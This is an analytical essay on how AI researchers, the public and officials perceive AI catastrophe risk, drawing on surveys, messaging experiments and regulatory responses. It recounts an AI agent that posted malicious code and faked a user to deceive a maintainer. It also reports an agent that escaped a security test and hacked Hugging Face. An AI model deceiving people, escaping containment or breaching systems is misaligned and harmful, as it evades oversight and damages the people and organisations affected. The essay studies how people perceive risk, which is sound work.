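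### Whether the experts are biased too

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Kestin and Soares suggest that selection can also lower the estimates, since people who choose a career in AI may be inclined to see less danger in it.

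Grace and colleagues got responses from only 15% of the researchers they contacted. To avoid attracting mainly worried people, they offered $50 and described the topic vaguely, and they found no sign of a large bias. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The first group may have learned something by thinking about it, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

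Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean hardly changed. The two surveys had different respondents, but this is still some evidence that researchers do not become more pessimistic simply because powerful AI seems closer.

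Christiano's warning is harder to interpret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* already put his probability of doom at 46% in 2025, in a list that mixes different definitions of the term, so his view may have changed mainly in how soon he expects trouble. That change alone could frighten an audience more. Wells, who had been reading about AI risks for some time, wrote that the lectures "made it feel more real and urgent".

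The lectures were also vivid. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's story of an AI agent in a safety evaluation that posted malicious code and then invented a fake user to help persuade the human maintainer to accept it. The story is memorable, but it is also evidence about how AI systems behave. One can't tell from the lecture how much of Christiano's estimate comes from the evidence and how much from its vividness.

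Some errors can be detected without knowing the true probability. A group that rates loss of control over AI as more likely than AI catastrophe in general is inconsistent, and so is a person who reacts equally strongly to a 0.1% risk and a 20% risk of the same disaster.

The public's estimates may be too unstable even for a comparison with experts. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers when they saw the odds of other rare events first. A difference that large can make the same people look about as worried as AI researchers or almost unconcerned.

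## Surveys of the public and of officials about AI harms

If people react to AI the way frightened travellers react to flying, we would expect many to worry about an AI catastrophe without thinking it likely. We would also expect their worry to depend little on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and to jump after a vivid event. Checking this against surveys requires distinguishing worry, estimated likelihood and salience, which news reports often treat as the same thing.

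### Worry, likelihood and priority

In September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is probably true, but it tells us little about how large they think the risk is, because someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both be very concerned.

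Questions about likelihood give lower but widely varying figures. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Americans became more negative about AI on other measures between 2025 and 2026, so the lower figure probably reflects a different question or sample rather than growing optimism.

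Few people treat AI as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their top two issues.

| What the question measured | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
| Likelihood | YouGov, October 2025, reported by SmarterArticles | 53% think AI is likely to destroy humanity |
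| Likelihood | The Argument, May–June 2026, reported by Jain | 27% think extinction because of AI is likely |
| Salience | The Argument, May–June 2026, reported by Jain | 6% name AI as one of their top two issues |

The gap between 73% and either of the likelihood figures suggests that many people worry about an AI catastrophe they don't expect, much as the traveller does. Their worry may still be reasonable, since a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023, would be enough to concern most people.

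In The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. They are nearly the opposite of the traveller, and more like the smokers and drivers whom Loewenstein and colleagues describe, who recognise a danger but feel little fear of it. Jain similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. But "don't care" is too strong, because a person can care about AI and still rank two other issues above it, especially if she expects any catastrophe to be a long way off.

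AI is also a low-priority concern outside the United States. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, draw on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, although only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

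The ranking may understate respondents' concern about AI. AI could worsen unemployment and mental health, so someone who fears losing her job to AI may well choose unemployment rather than AI from the list. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about AI is linked to such everyday problems. They also want to mobilise the public, and their paper recommends campaigning on these themes.

Other surveys confirm that people worry about harms that could affect their own lives. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% overall, followed by "cognitive dependency", or relying on AI to think, at 56%. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A lost job is easier to picture than human extinction and feels nearer, so the risk-as-feelings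 hypothesis predicts that people will fear it more. However, people may also fear job loss more because they think it is more likely.

People also seem to know most about the failures they can see for themselves. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios, based on real incidents, about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware that chatbots make things up but often unaware of problems in how developers collect and use data. In an earlier study that Li and colleagues cite, people thought most chatbot risks unlikely, except for misinformation and unhelpful answers. Ordinary users come across these failures, so both results fit the availability heuristic.

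### Whether worry follows likelihood

A good way to test sensitivity to probability is to tell some people that experts put a risk at 1% and others that they put it at 20%, then compare how worried the two groups are. Most polls ask everyone the same question and mention no probability.

By a rough calculation from The Argument's figures, about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. If thinking extinction likely had made no difference, the 27% of voters who thought so would have left AI out at the same 94% rate as voters overall. That would have been 25.4% of all voters, and the actual figure was 25%.

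That difference is remarkably small, even allowing for rounding. But an issue has to outrank almost every other to reach a voter's top two, and the people who thought extinction likely may have been much more worried about AI than the rest without ranking it that high.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the employees, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

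In both groups, however, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. The public therefore seems to reason about job losses much as insiders do, though with lower expectations of the technology. But the survey measured expectations, not fear, and the traveller's fear doesn't match her expectations, even though they are sensible too.

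Studies of policy preferences may seem to show that people respond to the size of a risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 wave of the nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans, and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems.

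In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

But people who call AI risky may mean that harm is likely, that it would be terrible, or just that they dislike AI. Those who just dislike AI might want strict rules regardless of how likely harm is. The affect heuristic predicts this pattern, so these correlations can't show that people respond to likelihood in particular.

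### Before and after the Hugging Face breach

On 22 July 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that an AI agent had escaped from a security test and hacked the startup Hugging Face. It is hard to think of a more vivid illustration of losing control of AI, short of someone being hurt, so worry ought to have risen.

Several polls published after the breach can't show whether it changed public concern about AI, because the interviews took place earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) came out on 18 August. Pew Research Center's finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% more excited than concerned, came out in September. Pew did the interviews for both between 22 and 28 June.

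These polls do show that opinion of AI was growing more negative before the breach. Semafor reports that 31% of Americans told Gallup in 2025 that AI does more harm than good, and nearly 40% said so in 2026. Gallup conducted its 2026 interviews in May. In Pew's surveys, people who were concerned about AI outnumbered those who were excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026.

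Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the breach. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. Given samples of about 1,400, the share of Americans expecting harm is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points.

However, an attack on an AI startup has little to do with most people's day-to-day lives, so they could have become more afraid of rogue AI without changing this answer. A brief jump in July could also have faded by September. Yet even then, with rogue agents in the news, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents, so rogue AI is evidently not the harm people fear most, despite all the films about it.

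A longer series shows a large rise in concern, but only among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives had the same three years of AI news, including the breach, so vividness alone can't explain the change, just as it couldn't explain the uneven reaction to the Washington air collision.

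Any rise in September would be hard to attribute to the breach anyway. On 10 September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic insiders had publicly warned that AI could end humanity within the decade. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in a week of such warnings. The warnings were frightening but also informative, because anyone who had assumed that the people building AI thought it safe had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

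A cleaner comparison would need a survey run just before the breach and again soon after it. The survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would make a good baseline for a later wave, because it ran from 16 June to 19 July, ending just before the breach, and repeated questions from February and March.

Internet searches also show how people respond to vivid events. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through a well-publicised 2023 statement on extinction risk and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People apparently responded more to a few identifiable deaths than to expert warnings of human extinction. But searches show interest, not necessarily fear, and some people may have been looking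 for ways to stop a harm that had already happened from happening again.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, in November 2022.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
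|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |

AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, by contrast, did not change between 2022 and 2023. Officials became much more pessimistic after ChatGPT turned AI from an abstraction into something they could try for themselves. The questions are too different to compare directly, but the researchers' estimate may have stayed the same because they already knew the technology.

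The officials may also have learned something, because a program that could hold a conversation was real evidence of how fast the field was moving for a person who had rarely thought about AI. Of the officials, 52% said they felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% said they felt adequately informed.

The officials mostly expected familiar problems. Looking ahead to 2025–2050, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. These answers are a poor guide to what national legislators think in 2026. They came from local officials before most of today's AI existed, and 57% of those officials thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

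The surveys also don't show whether officials misjudge or overweight small probabilities as other people do, because respondents were asked about the harms they expected and didn't have to act on a stated probability. The closest evidence comes from the hazardous waste sites discussed earlier, where regulators' decisions showed signs of the availability heuristic. But those regulators were appointed, and elected politicians also have to consider how voters will react. Giving legislators the kind of gambles that Tversky and Kahneman gave to students would be a more direct test.

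Officials may also start from different priorities. In the seven-country study, Lundgren and Tallberg identified an elite group of people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs. This group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. Many politicians come from this group, though most of its members are not politicians. People with secure jobs may have more to gain from AI and less to lose, so the difference needn't mean that either group is biased.

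### How much the answers can bear

How many people choose an answer in a survey often depends on the other options. Roser compared five US surveys that recruited participants at random. When Pew offered a middle answer, equally concerned and excited, 37% chose it and 9% were mainly positive. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March, and 34% were positive. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so we can be fairly confident about the direction of opinion, though not about its strength.

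Naming AI in a survey question may raise concern by making human extinction easier to picture. In an earlier YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should worry about technology in general as about AI. Yet 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. Quinnipiac's milder wording probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

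Answers about probability are weaker still, because people can give them without having thought about the matter before. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about what they would have scored by guessing. Daily users got 49% right, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

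People who know this little about AI may well make up an answer about extinction on the spot. This would help explain why college graduates' estimates of the risk depended so heavily on how researchers asked. The local officials could answer "don't know", and 24% did when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers. Without that option, they would have had to skip the question or guess.

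Some respondents don't try to answer truthfully, particularly in opt-in polls, which anyone can join. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so some of the people who told it that AI would probably destroy humanity may not have meant it. Such answers are unlikely to account for a majority, but they could add quite a few percentage points.

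Even a sincere survey answer requires no sacrifice from the respondent. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns. In the October 2025 American poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles describes it as puzzling that people can expect AI to destroy humanity and keep using it.

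A traveller who is afraid of a plane crash can avoid one by driving, but someone who worries about an AI catastrophe is just as exposed to it after giving up her chatbot. Her use of AI is therefore little evidence of whether her worry is real, whereas refusing to fly is considerable evidence that the traveller's fear is real.

Policy questions come closer to asking people to give something up. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

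But "slower development" is easy to accept if it sounds like somebody else's loss. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Asking them how long they would wait for such a cure in return for a given reduction in risk would show much more clearly how much weight they give that risk.

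## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Experiments can compare the effects of different messages because researchers decide what each person reads. Polls taken before and after a news event can't show which message, if any, changed people's minds. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 tested messages about AI risk on the public, using methods ranging from large preregistered experiments to focus groups. Some of their conclusions seem to conflict because the studies measured different things.

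### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say these warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people from the survey platform Prolific. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

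Three groups of participants each read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how significant they would be.

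The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. "Not significant" means the result could easily be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
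| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, and it just misses significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). Missing significance is a weak reason to dismiss the fall, because a strict adjustment also makes a real distraction easier to miss. The third experiment is a better reason because, judging roughly from its p-values, it rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale in any of the three ratings of immediate harms.

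In the first experiment, the existential headlines even made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms. This resembles Johnson and Tversky's finding that a sad newspaper article raised people's estimates of deaths from unrelated causes. But participants may also have reasoned that an AI system able to escape human control could certainly spread misinformation.

The capability question is hard to interpret. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, so a high rating could mean that they expected the harm or only that they thought it was possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. However, both of the clear increases they report for existential harms come from the capability question.

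Participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones, which Hoes and Gilardi take as a sign of a balanced view. Taken literally, these ratings would mean that a catastrophe for humanity matters about as much as misinformation or lost jobs. More probably, people give high ratings to anything that sounds bad and soon reach the top of the scale.

A rating scale also lets people report high concern about every risk. Newspapers, funders and regulators have limited money and attention, so extinction warnings could still divert both from present harms without changing anyone's ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, draws the same distinction, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current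 AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the evidence supports this more cautious claim.

### Stories, statistics and wording

Unlike the headline experiment, which varied the harm, another experiment kept the harm the same and varied whether people read about one victim or many. It drew on the *identifiable victim effect*, the widely held idea that people will spend more to save a known person than to save someone who exists only as a statistic. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) was the first paper to list and test possible causes of the effect.

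Ward, Noetel and colleagues (2024), in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, had 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one short story and rate their concern before and after. The stories covered risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had one version about an individual victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, which the researchers edited to keep length and tone similar.

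Concern rose after both kinds of story, and it rose 0.06 points more after those about individuals (plausible range about 0.01 to 0.11). The post announcing the results does not give the length of the rating scale, but 0.06 points would be tiny on the usual five- or seven-point scale. Most of the rise therefore came from reading about the risk at all or from answering the same question twice. The experiment cannot separate these two effects because every group read a story.

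Ward and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a third factor. By this estimate, how vivid participants found the story accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 difference, and how controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none. The remaining 0.02 could be chance, so they concluded that vividness fully explained the effect. That conclusion is too strong, because the remainder is a third of the effect and the data can't show whether it is real. They also varied the victim rather than the vividness, so participants may have rated a story as more vivid because it worried them more.

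The post also contradicts itself. Its text says participants found the individual stories more vivid, but a figure caption says they found them less vivid. The mediation results agree with the text. If vivid stories raise concern, vividness can explain the greater concern about individual victims only if their stories were more vivid. The caption is probably a mistake, but confirming this would require the original ratings.

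The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented and set in the future, whereas the others came from news reports. A story can thus be effective even if nothing like it has happened. Ward and colleagues recommend vivid stories to people who want to draw attention to AI risks, but say they are not judging whether more concern is good. They suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too concerned about nuclear power.

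Results from charity appeals suggest caution about relying on stories of single victims. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports finding no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. It also cites studies in which stories about individuals produced less support for policies to help than statistics did. Readers may see one person's suffering as bad luck and a statistic as a problem for government. A campaigner's story about one victim could therefore raise concern but reduce support for regulation. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a milder mismatch. Their personalised stories made risks feel closer more consistently than they changed attitudes.

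Concrete detail can even accompany lower concern. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), technology students rated their concern at 3.70 on average for risks the survey named outright and 3.10 for risks embedded in realistic scenarios. For privacy, the rating fell from 3.98 to 3.14 when the risk appeared in a smart-home scenario. But students had to notice the danger in the smart-home description themselves, whereas a story about a victim makes it obvious. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well students spot risks than of whether vivid harms frighten them.

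Smaller choices of wording may matter less than campaigners think. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human-like terms had a negligible immediate effect on people's views, whereas reading a text explicitly about risk did shift them. The researchers suggest that people respond more to the substance of a text than to such language. But a text about risk can be both more informative and more frightening than one that isn't, so either the information or the fear could have caused the shift.

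### Which messages people pick

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would get Americans to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The researchers used a forced-choice method called *maximum difference scaling*. Each participant saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. She did this 15 times, so she saw each message three or four times on average. The simplest score is the share of a message's appearances in which people picked it as most compelling, minus the share in which they picked it as least compelling. A message shown 1,000 times that was picked as most compelling 400 times and least compelling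 150 times would score 0.25. A score of zero means that people picked it as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children did about as well as each other, so that theme depended least on wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk ranked last.

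This method prevents people from calling every message very important, but its scores are only relative. Someone who finds all 18 messages alarming still has to reject one from each set of four, and so does someone who finds them all dull. Existential risk could therefore come last even if its messages would move many people who saw only those messages.

The choices don't show how likely participants think each harm is either. A participant may think extinction quite likely and still pick a message about jobs, because she can see what a petition about jobs would achieve. Another may pick a message about children because harm to a child would be terrible, even though he thinks it rare. The choices therefore don't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about existential risk made it seem more possible, since a message can change what people think even when other messages attract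 more of their attention.

Trippenbach and colleagues sometimes claim more than their results show. They say that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", but they measured neither. In the abstract, they call existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, yet in their own breakdown it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower a theme's average considerably. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

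The jobs messages succeeded, but they may not lead to much action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages do badly. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be an exception, since they count it among the successes in raising public concern. They explain this by saying that viewers had grown up with images of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

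The paper cites *Risk as Feelings*, which offers a theory of why people misjudge risks, to support its advice that campaigners use emotional messages. It acknowledges that news of a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot can make people think such deaths are more common than they are, but argues that these stories are useful for raising the political importance of AI "regardless of how common they may be". The hope is that anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, though the paper admits that governments may stop at symbolic measures. Someone who shares that goal may find this approach acceptable, but would have to tolerate the public misjudging how common these harms are.

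### A real incident in place of a warning

If people need a link to experience, a real incident might succeed where abstract warnings fail. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports focus group results that suggest this. In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026 and again on 13 and 20 August.

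The script started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and finally to regulation. In the first round, the reason it gave for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how an escaped OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days investigating the incident, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable" persuasive effect and says participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

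That is believable, but the report gives neither scores nor the number of participants, so nobody can check how large the effect was. Engagious also didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed several things at once:

- It removed the company heads, whom conservatives had found unconvincing.
- It added the breach.
- It acknowledged openly that AI risk can sound like science fiction.
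- It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

Any of these could have made the script more persuasive. The third may also explain why people in the second round brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, since the script had just mentioned Hollywood.

The breach was informative as well as vivid, so the response to it shouldn't be attributed to vividness alone. Someone who had thought that AI systems deceive people and break out of tests only in films now had reason to raise her estimate of the danger, though one incident isn't enough to determine by how much. Conservatives may also have been reasonable to be unmoved by the company heads, if they suspected them of exaggerating the power of their own products. But people who build the technology presumably know more about where it is heading than one can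 learn from a single breach.

First-round participants supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an off switch for use in a crisis. Some of the others, such as stronger controls on chip exports and more local say over data centres, obviously appeal to people who never think about rogue AI. Support for such a package is therefore a poor measure of fear. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation", so the wording of the policy question would affect the result.

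Engagious also tried an optimistic script, but participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. Engagious calls the script's arguments weak. A script with stronger arguments would have been a better test, since people usually hear AI's defenders as well as its critics.

### Estimates before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares asked the audience at their Harvard event on 11 March 2026 to estimate a probability, which neither a dial nor a forced choice provides. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered Kestin's questions for 35 minutes and the audience's for another 13, so both researchers were on stage at the event they were evaluating.

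People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same one both times. Of the other 35, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is over 3,700 times as likely if upward moves are more common than downward ones as it is if both are equally likely. That makes chance a poor explanation, but without a comparison group the result doesn't show why people moved. Some may have wanted to agree with the speaker, although the survey's anonymity should have reduced this.

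The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. About 180 people came to the talk, 129 answered the first survey, and 40 of those did not answer the second. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the responses of those who answered both surveys would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

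Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for people who had heard a great deal about it. However, the organisers asked about prior knowledge only afterwards. People who had just heard several striking new arguments might well decide that they had known little before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had heard a little. Confidence tended to rise more among those who raised their estimates. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs instead of becoming confused. But a misleading talk could also raise both people's estimates and their confidence in them, so the pattern doesn't show that the new estimates were better.

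### Concern, appeal, estimates and policy support

The five studies are easier to reconcile once one sets out what each of them measured.

| Study | What people reported | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Ratings of AI's capability, likelihood and impact | People who saw no headlines |
| Ward and colleagues | Concern | People who read statistics, and their own earlier answers |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The most and least compelling of four messages | Other messages |
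| Engagious | Reactions to a script and support for policies | Groups who heard an earlier script |
| Kestin and Soares | Probability, confidence and priority | Their own earlier answers |

These measures can change independently, as a flyer's fear and her estimate of the risk can. In the first round of dial tests, people supported regulation without worrying about catastrophe. Calling a message "effective" therefore means little without specifying which measure it changed, and a campaigner, a regulator and a teacher might each want to change a different one.

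An estimate is the measure closest to what distortion means, but a change in it can still be justified. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows what one would need to know:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the danger is real / how likely it is if the danger is not)

The same rise in percentage points can be a modest change for one listener and a drastic one for another. A person who goes from 50% to 70% moves from odds of 1:1 to 7:3, so she is treating what she heard as about 2.3 times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. That may be sensible for someone who had never heard the arguments. A person who goes from 5% to 25% also rises by 20 points, but her odds move from 1:19 to 1:3, so she is treating the same message as more than six times more likely if the danger is real.

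Nobody knows how much a talk, a headline or the Hugging Face breach should change an estimate of the risk. A listener should also allow for the source. She already knew from the book's title that Soares would argue for a high risk, so his doing so is no evidence of one. Only arguments that were better than she expected should have raised her estimate. It isn't necessarily suspicious that none of the newcomers lowered their estimates, because they all heard the same talk, and if it was better than they expected, they should all have raised them.

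Distortion is easier to detect when the frequency of a harm has been measured. Researchers could give two groups the same figure, in a format that people understand, and add a victim's story for only one group. If the story makes no claim about frequency, any difference between the groups' estimates would be distortion. No such figure exists for AI catastrophe, but researchers could still present plain and vivid versions of the same argument and ask for estimates before and after. Ward and colleagues came fairly close to this with their paired stories, but they gave the statistics to only one group and asked people how concerned they were, not how likely they thought the harm was.

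## How officials responded to particular AI harms

Surveys and experiments mostly record what people say about AI risk. Officials also act on it, and researchers can date those actions and compare them with how common each harm is. If officials react to AI the way fearful travellers react to flying, they should respond most strongly to vivid, immediate harms, regardless of how often those harms occur.

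The table compares a 2023 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi, the deaths of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Robotaxis are the closest match to flying because regulators can count both crashes and miles driven.

| Question | Cruise crash | Teenagers' deaths | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| How vivid was it? | A car dragged an injured woman | Named children, grieving parents and saved conversations | AI agents escaped from a test, but nobody was hurt |
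| How near was it? | The cars were already on city streets | Most teenagers already used chatbots | The break-in had happened, but any catastrophe lay in the future |
| What did the frequency data say? | Crash rates existed, but not enough miles to compare deaths | Nobody knew how many deaths chatbots had caused | Companies had disclosed a few incidents out of an unknown number of tests |
| What was an early official action? | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry | Members of Congress proposed bills |
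| How fast was it? | 22 days after the crash | 16 days after the second family sued | Within 2 days of OpenAI's disclosure |

Members of Congress responded fastest, but their bills had the least immediate effect. Any member can propose a bill within days, but it changes nothing until it passes. California could take Cruise's cars off the road because the state had issued the permits. How quickly officials act therefore depends on the powers they already have as well as on how alarmed they are.

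### Robotaxis and their crash rates

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

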